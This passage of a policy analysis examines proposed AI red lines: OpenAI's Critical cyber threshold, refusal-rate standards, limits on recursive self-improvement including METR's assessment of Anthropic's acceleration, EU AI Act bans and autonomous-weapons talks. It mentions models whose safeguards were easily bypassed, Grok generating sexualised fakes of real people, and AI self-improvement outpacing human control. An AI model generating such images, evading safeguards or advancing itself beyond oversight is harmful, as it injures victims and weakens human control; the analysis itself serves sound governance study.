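*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework by mid-August. OpenAI had promised rules that would cover training as well as release. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. These steps changed its practice, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the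 framework by the end of November. It classified the GPT-6.2 models using the existing High and Critical levels.

### Two readings of the same release

On the favourable reading, the threshold worked. OpenAI had written it down more than a year earlier, admitted that a valuable product might have reached it, and accepted delays and restrictions that its competitors did not face. Without a published level, the public might never have learned that Astra was more dangerous than its predecessors. Infobae reports that after the launch, OpenAI tightened the default limits for GPT-6.2, which made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity tasks.

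It is harder to say how much of this the threshold caused. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face breach, which would have given it a reason to improve security even if no model had come near the Critical level. The clearest effects of the threshold are the pause in non-compliant Astra work from 7 August and the monitoring that OpenAI extended that day to all use of Astra with tools. The threshold probably also led to the limits on advanced cyber functions, although OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since its first High model in February.

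On the other reading, the Critical level was never a red line, because OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's framework always allowed a Critical model to go ahead with sufficient safeguards, and Schuett and colleagues' definition of a red line rules out that exception. This reading is correct about the definition. OpenAI had promised only a conditional halt, so it would be unfair to accuse it of crossing a red line by releasing the model, but campaigners are also wrong to cite the Critical level as an example of a company red line.

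The level also did not determine which models OpenAI released. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September, held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and then released GPT-6.2 Astra. In an internal test on recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5 per cent of attempts, up from 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Both models are at the Critical level, and a model could become far more dangerous without crossing another threshold because, as Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, there is no higher level to test for.

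The Critical level worked as a capability threshold, but it was loosely enforced. OpenAI added safeguards because of it and decided for itself when they were sufficient.

### What this means for a common threshold

If campaigners accept the favourable reading, they can ask every developer to adopt OpenAI's trigger, but they would also need a common standard for safeguards. Suppose two companies have models with Astra's abilities. One model refuses 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in a shared test and the other refuses 59 per cent, but both companies declare the risk sufficiently minimised. If the rule standardised only the trigger, both could release their models. A minimum refusal rate, measured by an outside tester using new prompts, would at least distinguish between them.

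Such a minimum could also stop safeguards from getting weaker between releases. Infobae reports that in early tests, the GPT-6.2 models' rules were easier to bypass than GPT-6 Astra's, even though the newer models were better at cyberattacks. OpenAI then adjusted the limits on what the models would answer. With a common minimum, OpenAI would have had to show that the adjustment was enough to meet it.

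If campaigners want a red line in the strict sense, they can keep the trigger and replace the consequence with "do not release". But they would then lose their best argument for harmonisation, which is that the companies already accept the limit. Governments would also have to make OpenAI withdraw at least three models it has released at the Critical level, or exempt those models and set the limit higher.

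The consequence of reaching a company threshold can weaken when the threshold moves into a legal setting. OpenAI's compliance document repeats the Critical cyber definition almost word for word as "Tier 3", but leaves out the instruction to halt development. Instead, OpenAI will not deploy a model while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The older framework still applies, so OpenAI has not withdrawn the halt, but a regulator who copied only the legal version would get the threshold without the instruction to halt.

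A common minimum also depends on when campaigners calculate it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In 2025, campaigners could have told governments that both companies had promised to stop in some circumstances. That overlap shrank after February because Anthropic's promise now depended on its lead over competitors.

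This is an argument against basing red lines only on voluntary policies, since any company can lower the common minimum by rewriting its own policy. It is also an argument for a binding rule, because a company that refuses to stop for fear of being overtaken would lose that reason if its competitors had to stop too. The rule would have to cover foreign developers and open-weight models, or companies could still use the same excuse.

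The companies' levels do not match either. Google DeepMind (2025) uses its own "critical capability levels", applies safeguards before a model reaches them, and added a separate set of "tracked capability levels" in April 2026. Two models that their makers call critical may therefore have different abilities. Harmonising the levels would have to start with running the same tests on both companies' models.

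OpenAI now wants shared definitions of high-quality evidence and agreed baselines for how rigorous safeguards must be, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Outsiders had neither when OpenAI declared Astra safe enough to release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports their argument that common standards would keep careful developers from losing out to less careful ones.

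They suggested perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. It takes little compute to calculate, but companies' scores would be comparable only if they used the same text and divided it into units in the same way. Perplexity also measures general ability, so a limit based mainly on it would repeat the mistake that CeSIA saw in hindsight in a ban at the level of GPT-3. It could stop a model that is excellent at medicine and poor at hacking, while allowing a smaller model trained specifically to break into computers.

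## Limiting AI that improves itself: one candidate from example to demand

One of the eight examples in the Global Call of September 2025 covered both self-improvement and self-replication. A year later, two of the Call's three organisers asked governments to limit self-improvement before anything else, and their demand did not include self-replication.

Five months before the Call's launch, OpenAI had already set High and Critical levels for self-improvement but not for self-replication. It feared that self-improvement could lead to a rapid acceleration that would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo.

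Separating self-replication from recursive self-improvement also helps anyone drafting a rule. An investigator can usually date when a system copied itself. Recursive self-improvement is a gradual change in how companies do research, with no particular day on which the work passes from people to AI. AI systems write more of the code and run more of the experiments for the next model, and people do less.

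Participants in the London workshop of December 2025 discussed a sharper boundary, an outright ban on AI systems that update their own weights in real time, including by "online learning", where a system keeps learning while it is in use. An inspector could check whether a model's weights had changed since its developer last trained it. But the ban would miss the main route to self-improvement, in which a finished model with fixed weights helps to build its successor. The Future Society reports that participants knew companies were already using AI to improve AI, and that they expected any limit on this to be contentious because the process is continuous.

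### The demand and its reasons

CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect issued the *Statement on RSI 2026* on 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. Its demand reads, "Limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely." By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, including the Future of Life Institute, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and the computer scientists Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Steve Omohundro. No developer of leading models had signed, and the list was far shorter than the Global Call's at its launch.

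The signatories argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that AI which improves itself would dangerously widen the gap. Suppose a regulator takes 18 months to write and adopt a safety test. If AI progress doubles in speed, those 18 months bring what used to be three years of progress. If it speeds up fivefold, they bring seven and a half years' worth, and the test may have been designed for models that nobody uses any more.

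This is a good argument for slowing AI progress, but it applies whatever is causing the speed. A company that doubled its pace by buying more chips would widen the gap just as much. Self-improvement deserves separate treatment because each new model can speed up work on the next, so the gap may grow faster with every round. People may also lose the ability to follow research they are supposed to supervise.

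A limit would also delay the expected benefits of automated research. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI expects this research to make advanced AI cheaper, help defend critical infrastructure and strengthen alignment research, which aims to keep AI systems in line with human values. However, faster safety research would not speed up parliaments or standards bodies, so it would close only part of the gap.

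The signatories also point out that companies already recognise the danger of crossing a self-improvement threshold. OpenAI used almost the same words as the campaigners when it wrote that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today. But OpenAI meant fully autonomous self-improvement, which it said was not happening, so the commitment did not require it to stop anything.

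The two sides also want different consequences. OpenAI proposed shared measurements of self-improvement and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. InfoCom reports that OpenAI did not intend these standards as a licensing scheme or mandatory testing before release. The campaigners want an independent authority with enforcement powers, and they want it to cover models that a company uses only internally.

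They note that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and ask governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that outsiders can verify. They do not say what level the threshold should be, so governments that took up the demand would have to start from the companies' numbers, which differ widely. They also do not specify who would decide that self-improvement had become safe.

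### How much faster is too fast

In its earlier policy, Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used in training with how efficiently developers use it. If a company trains with ten times as much computation and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year on average from early 2018 to early 2024. It set the threshold at two years of such growth in one year, which is a 1,225-fold increase (35 × 35), and rounded this to about 1,000-fold.

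Because growth compounds, a thousandfold increase is only twice the usual pace. The threshold applied to the world's most capable model, and Anthropic could treat it as reached before the year was over, based on a projection.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that brings about a generation's improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

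If "several months" means six, a company could go through six and a half generations before it met the lagging indicator. That much progress would have taken two and a half years at the 2024 pace. The two companies' levels can be compared by assuming that effective compute also grew 35-fold a year in 2024. Six months at Anthropic's doubled pace would then multiply effective compute by 35, while six months at OpenAI's fivefold pace would multiply it by 35^2.5, or about 7,200.

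*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, argues that both of OpenAI's indicators come too late. A model that already does research better than the best humans, it argues, is not an early warning. The post also objects that OpenAI does not define a generation, a superhuman researcher or "several months", so nobody could show that the level had been reached. The best-measured trend is the efficiency of the first stage of training, for which the research group Epoch AI gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The post suggests that even a fivefold acceleration might be undetectable with such uncertainty.

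That last claim is slightly overstated, since the interval spans a factor of about three, which is less than five. The objection is stronger against Anthropic's twofold threshold, which would fit well inside the interval. But the post adds that recent gains have come mostly from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely.

The post's alternative is to halt development when a model's time horizon passes two months. The non-profit METR measures time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The two-month limit is based on the time a good researcher might need to write a paper for a leading AI conference, though the post calls the figure somewhat arbitrary.

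This is a much clearer trigger than "superhuman", but it is expensive to test because testers would need tasks that take people around two months each. Having one person do each of 50 such tasks to establish how long they take would require 100 months of skilled work.

| Proposal | Level | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global Call's example, 2025 | Systems that can "significantly" improve themselves without authorisation | No building or deploying them |
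| OpenAI's High level | Equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tighter security |
| OpenAI's Critical level | A superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | Halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic's earlier policy | Twice the average pace of 2018 to 2024 | Stronger safeguards |
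| LessWrong post, May 2026 | A time horizon of two months | Halt |
| Civil-society statement, September 2026 | None | Limit self-improvement until it is safe |

If campaigners merged the companies' levels into a common minimum, as CeSIA once suggested, the minimum would be near OpenAI's fivefold pace, because the two companies would not agree before that point that a threshold had been passed. A government worried about the gap between AI and institutions would probably want to act much earlier.

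The policies in force in late 2026 do not settle the matter. OpenAI was still using its 2025 levels in November 2026. Anthropic still uses its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but it has weakened its pledge to pause, so reaching the threshold does not by itself oblige the company to stop.

### Whether Anthropic has reached a doubled pace

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

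If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. By the same calculation, AI would have to do half the work to double the pace and 80 per cent to reach OpenAI's fivefold level. This leaves out any help Claude gives people with the rest of their work, but it shows that the 26 per cent figure is compatible with Anthropic's other finding that month, that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace.

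Both findings came from the company that the threshold is meant to restrain. The LessWrong post had criticised a similar problem at OpenAI. OpenAI's published test results for GPT-5.5 included outside evaluations for every tracked danger except self-improvement.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test scores, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before October 2025, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

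Whether this amounts to a doubling caused by AI depends on the calculation. The main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Attributing 80 per cent of that 0.9 increase to AI gives about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. The table compares this with the other readings.

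| Reading | Pace compared with before | Has it doubled? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Nearly, and perhaps already |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Depends on the method |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times | No |
| Only the part due to AI | About 1.7 times (1.4 to 2.4) | Probably not yet |

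A regulator with a limit of two could reach either verdict from this evidence, but for now every row leads to the same verdict under OpenAI's limit of five.

METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, which was the average pace of 2018 to 2024. If progress just before October 2025 was already 1.5 times as fast as that average, a further 1.9-fold increase would make it almost three times as fast as the average. This may help explain why METR researcher Ajeya Cotra took a firmer view than the main estimate suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

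Outsiders cannot easily check her reading, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would have helped other developers speed up too. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy, which would again leave the company to judge for itself whether it had met the threshold.

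The assessment is still much better evidence than staff impressions. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. If the whole company's output had risen in proportion, its models would be improving far more than twice as fast. Employees may overestimate the help they get, or their experiments may still have to wait for computing power. Either way, self-reported productivity would make a poor trigger. This is a problem for OpenAI's High level, which depends on how much a model helps each researcher.

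Most of these gains came from unreleased models, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered those models. This supports the campaigners' demand that an authority also oversee internal use.

### The specification problem

AI researchers were divided over this red line a year before the campaigners put it first. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. The 25 included seven who worked at leading AI companies, four who had left them, and nine academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, which is close to the campaigners' reason.

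The interviewees agreed on the danger but were split on red lines. Field and his colleagues defined a red line loosely, as a limit that should trigger "a big response" by developers or governments, so even the supporters may not have wanted a ban. The study is useful mainly for the researchers' arguments, not for estimating how common each view is, because the sample was only 25 people and was not random. One author also developed the interview themes alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the interviewees into camps.

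The most important argument from Field and colleagues is what they call the specification problem. The more exactly someone defines a threshold, the less closely it matches the risk it is meant to capture. "AI must not improve itself beyond human control" describes the risk well, but no inspector could test for it. An inspector could test "A company's models must not gain more than a set number of points a year on a given index", but a burst of progress in mathematics could breach that rule without any loss of control. A company could also comply with it while people stopped understanding how its models were being built.

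The specification problem arises even if every company is honest, so it is not quite Goodhart's law. In METR's estimates, for example, different analyses of the benchmarks put the pace anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and nobody had to cheat to produce the difference. A legislator who wrote one of these methods into law would get a clear answer, but the method might be a poor measure of the danger.

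The researchers also raised practical objections. One at a leading AI company thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Others noted that it is unclear what counts as self-improvement, since even ordinary software that makes code run faster helps produce better AI. Like CeSIA, a researcher who had left such a company worried about drawing a line too early or too late.

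Another argued that AI might reach any threshold set in the near term and that this might be "not that big of a deal". The events of 2026 partly support him. Anthropic may have doubled its pace, and METR found that human researchers still controlled the process and used AI largely as an assistant. But a threshold on pace is meant to preserve time for institutions to respond, and the loss of that time would not be visible on the day a company crossed the threshold. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, and it saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration.

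Supporters of a line can reply that a gradual process needs one because nothing else marks when to act. If each month's research looks much like the last, a company can always wait another month. Drink-driving laws deal with a similar problem. The risk of crashing rises gradually with each drink and doesn't jump at the legal limit, but the limit works because it gives drivers and police a fixed point.

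Self-improvement is harder to measure than drunk driving, and the penalty could be much heavier. A breath test is cheap and quick, two police officers will get nearly the same result, and a driver who fails can be back on the road the following year. METR needed 11 weeks and privileged access to produce an estimate with a wide margin of error, and a halt in development could cost a company billions of dollars. The reply therefore shows that governments should choose a line, even a somewhat arbitrary one, but not that they can attach a drastic consequence to a single measurement.

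A sensible compromise would tie the consequence to the strength of the evidence. If the upper end of an independent estimate reached twice the old pace, the company would have to let in outside reviewers and explain its safeguards. If the lower end also reached twice the old pace, the company would have to stop using its newest models for AI research until the reviewers were satisfied. METR's main estimate ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, so Anthropic would face a review but could keep using its newest models for AI research.

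Several interviewees preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring to fixed limits. The METR assessment suggests that governments would still have to set some rules, above all on who may redact the results. They would also need to decide in advance how to respond to alarming findings, or reporting would only show them that the gap was widening.

### Limiting how often AI can improve AI

In late November 2026, the two companies proposed limits that don't require measuring how much of the acceleration is due to AI. OpenAI proposed its series of shared capability thresholds, under which a model of a given ability would face the same requirements whether people or AI had built it. At the first threshold, according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, developers would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. But OpenAI did not give a number for any of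 the thresholds.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He proposed that a law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, so he is proposing to slow self-improvement rather than prohibit every form of it.

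The effect of a delay depends on how quickly one model follows another. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, roughly six weeks apart. If each had depended entirely on its predecessor, a 14-day wait would have stretched the gap between models from six weeks to eight and cut the pace by a quarter. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have cut it by about 60 to 70 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

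A fixed wait has more effect as development gets faster. Even if AI cut the work on each model to a few days, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds of improvement a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. An inspector would need the date the company finished a model, the date it first used that model for research, and enough access to confirm both. Nobody would have to estimate how much development had sped up or decide what caused it.

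The word "new" raises a milder form of the specification problem. A company that made small changes to one model every week, instead of training another every six weeks, could claim that it never had a new model and therefore never had to wait. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a wait whenever a model's scores rose by a set margin over those of the last version to complete its wait. They would then have to choose the tests and the margin, but a mistake would delay a developer by a few weeks, which is much less harmful than a wrongly ordered halt.

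## Prohibitions that governments have adopted or are negotiating

The speed limits on self-improvement are still proposals, but governments have written some other candidate red lines into law. The best-known are in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists banned practices and has applied since 2 February 2025. Most of these bans are use red lines, and none mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication.

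### What campaigners asked for in 2021 and what they got

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with a short list of prohibitions. That November, 114 civil society organisations, in *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), asked for a longer list with fewer conditions. The table compares the draft, their demands and the law that came into force in August 2024.

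| Practice | Draft of April 2021 | Demand of November 2021 | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Include private actors and drop several conditions | Ban for governments and companies, with conditions |
| Live biometric identification in public places | Ban on police use, with exceptions | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Ban on police use, with narrower exceptions |
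| Biometric identification from recordings | No ban | Ban | No ban, but police need authorisation |
| Manipulation | Ban if it is likely to cause physical or psychological harm | Ban whether or not it causes harm | Ban if it is likely to cause "significant harm" |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predicting crimes | No ban | Ban on police and court use | Ban on predictions about a person based only on profiling or personality |
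| Profiling in immigration enforcement | No ban | Ban where it restricts the right to asylum | No ban |

The organisations got much of what they wanted on social scoring. The final ban covers scoring "by governments or companies", according to EBX News' *The European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024). Legislators also removed the draft's reference to people's "trustworthiness", which would have let a city escape the ban by claiming to score something else. They kept the condition that the scoring take place "over a certain period of time".

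The ban also applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is either in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or disproportionate to the person's conduct. A city that moved people down the housing list because of overdue library books would meet both conditions. A bank that refused a loan because the applicant had defaulted on the last one would probably meet neither. An insurer that charged drivers more because they paid their phone bills late is a harder case, and "disproportionate" is no more precise than "substantial" in the lines on weapons. *Prohibited practices*, a page on the bans by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. The Commission's guidelines on the article are not binding, and came out two days after the bans began to apply.

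The organisations had less success with remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by matching faces on camera against a database. They wanted the ban to cover all users and identification from recordings, with no exceptions for the police. The final ban still covers only live use by the police in public places. Officers may use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for missing people, victims of certain crimes and suspects in serious crimes. The list of serious crimes shrank from 32 types in the draft to 16.

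Narrowing the exceptions limits the reasons for a search, but not the number of people each search affects. Suppose police scan 100,000 passers-by at a station to find one murder suspect, and the software wrongly matches one face in 1,000. It would flag about 100 innocent people, and the police would have scanned everyone else's face too. This is why the organisations objected to the exceptions themselves, not just their number.

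The result on manipulation was mixed. The organisations had argued that distorting someone's behaviour is a harm in itself, so nobody should have to prove a further one. The final wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, still requires harm, which must now be "significant". But the harm no longer has to be physical or psychological, so a large financial loss could count. The ban also covers systems that distort behaviour even if nobody intended it.

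The table shows that the organisations were more successful at restricting companies than the state. The bans on private social scoring and on reading employees' emotions restrict businesses, while most of the failed demands would have taken tools away from police forces and border agencies. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban on live biometric identification without the exceptions, but national governments negotiated them back in. The governments understood the technology and knew how to define it, but wanted to keep using it.

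The organisations also wanted a quick way to add prohibitions, because the draft let the Commission add to the list of high-risk systems but not to the list of prohibitions. They did not get one. The Commission reviews the prohibitions every year, but changing them takes a new law. The first test of this arrangement came in 2026.

### The ban on intimate deepfakes and child abuse material

Two new prohibitions under Article 5 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs. The other covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These were the first additions to Article 5 since the EU adopted the Act, according to *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*.

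The immediate cause of the ban was a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that Grok had briefly let users make sexualised fakes of real people, including an image of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament and one of the ban's architects, thought the Commission had lacked the tools and perhaps the determination to deal with it. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), he decided that "instead of reprimanding platforms, we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it".

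The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a bill to amend the AI Act, did not contain the ban. National governments added one in March 2026, and Parliament included its own version at the same time, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban took about nine months from the governments' proposal to its first day of application, compared with almost four years for the original list. That is fast for EU legislation, but lawmakers already had a suitable bill under discussion and hardly anyone defended the apps.

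Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) lists the three parts of the ban. Nobody may market an AI system in the EU for making such content, market one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, or use one to make it. The first and third parts are ordinary red lines on use. The second is closer to a rule about capability because, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out, it applies to general-purpose image generators whose makers never intended them for this.

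The line discussed at the London workshop was stricter, because it would have barred any public system able to generate sexual images of children. The EU instead lets a company sell a capable model if its safeguards are reasonable, which leaves regulators to decide how many failures are acceptable. If safeguards blocked 99.9 per cent of a million attempts, 1,000 images would get through, with up to 1,000 victims, and a court might still find the safeguards reasonable.

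Testing may be easier under the EU AI Act than under the London proposal. The Act's prohibition on child abuse material is subject to a "without right" defence under national law, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This defence could protect authorised testers in countries whose law allows for them, but it would not permit every company to test.

The ban took effect on time, but enforcement had barely begun. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and that people can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. On the first day, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services. It also published draft guidelines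 on the new bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so once again companies had to comply before the guidance was final.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators that were due by August 2025, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too short to judge a ban. Large companies have assets in Europe from which fines can be collected, but the makers of a nudification site may have no office or money in the EU, so blocking it will probably depend on app stores, search engines and payment companies.

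### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

The EU is not typical in what it has prohibited. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a draft working paper of August 2026, gives the widest count of other governments' prohibitions. It covers the EU and 19 countries and territories with no developer of the most advanced models, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom.

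Five researchers found 127 prohibitions in laws, regulatory guidance, national strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. The 101 documents they kept either define general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or respond to its particular risks. They extracted every relevant provision, usually counting one per section, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers sorted the prohibitions into those on uses, on capabilities and on outcomes, with the last group banning harmful results regardless of design or intent.

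This scheme has no separate class for behaviour red lines, so a rule that software must not deceive people could count under capability or outcome, depending on its wording. The researchers chose this scheme because legislatures nearly always regulate people and companies, and sorting only by behaviour and use would have put almost every prohibition in the same class.

The researchers classified 90 prohibitions as concerning a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, and about half name a way to detect a breach. Only about a fifth of the capability prohibitions, or about five of the 24, are in binding law, and about two fifths name a way to detect a breach. Ten of the 24 come from the United Arab Emirates, six from Australia and three from India. More than half of the use prohibitions come from the EU, Brazil and Taiwan.

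These counts indicate which topics governments write about, not how strict they are. A long section with several bans may count once, while another government's bans count separately because they are in separate sections. The figures also include bills that may never pass and guidance that only describes what companies "should" do. The researchers left out general laws with no link to AI, so a country that has long punished making biological weapons may appear to have no relevant prohibition.

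Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 per cent do not say how anyone would notice a breach. The rest usually rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself. Only about eight identify an outside monitor, such as Singapore's returning officer, who supervises elections. Absolute bans are the least likely to name a method, partly because many are in criminal law, where the police investigate complaints without the statute having to say so. That works if a victim knows about the offence and reports it, but it works badly for a dangerous capability, which has no victim until someone uses it.

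The next table compares the prohibitions with the seven domains from the London workshop.

| Workshop domain | What the researchers found |
| --- | --- |
| Manipulation and children's safety | Well covered, especially in the EU, Brazil, the UK and Taiwan |
| Human rights and justice | 15 prohibitions, of which 12 concern surveillance and three concern AI replacing judges |
| Loss of control | Several prohibitions, nearly three quarters of them in Emirati documents |
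| CBRN weapons | One |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | None |
| Control of critical infrastructure | None |
| Autonomous weapons | Not counted, because the study excluded defence |

Governments that address the same danger do not prohibit the same thing. To address loss of control, Emirati ethics documents forbid AI to hurt or deceive humans autonomously, New South Wales limits self-replication and asks for kill switches, and India wants human approval for critical actions. These rules share no threshold or trigger, and none of the 127 prohibitions defines a capability level at which it takes effect.

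Eight of the EU's Article 5 prohibitions, including those on scraping facial images and live biometric identification, fit none of the six domains that the Global Call's organisers reported from their workshops. Those domains therefore leave out the largest group of binding AI prohibitions that the researchers found.

### Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

Military uses of AI fall outside both the AI Act and the mapping, so red lines on them have to come from armed forces' own rules or from international agreements. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, the leaders of the two largest AI powers, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed one such red line, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

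This was a political statement, with no inspections or penalties. It covers less than the Global Call's example, which would also keep AI out of "critical command decisions". A president who approved without question whatever response the warning software recommended would still comply with the statement.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for much longer. In an interview with the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the UN debate to a 2013 report by a human rights investigator. Since 2014, countries have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

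An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A drone that a pilot steers and fires from a distance is not autonomous in this sense. The campaign Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. A system that shoots down incoming missiles could therefore stay legal.

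The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference, after a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty has 128 members and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

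Early on 21 November, the conference agreed on a compromise. The experts will spend two years drafting an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The compromise goes further than an agreement to keep talking, because the experts now have a draft to produce and a deadline, but it falls well short of the binding agreement by the end of 2026 that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for.

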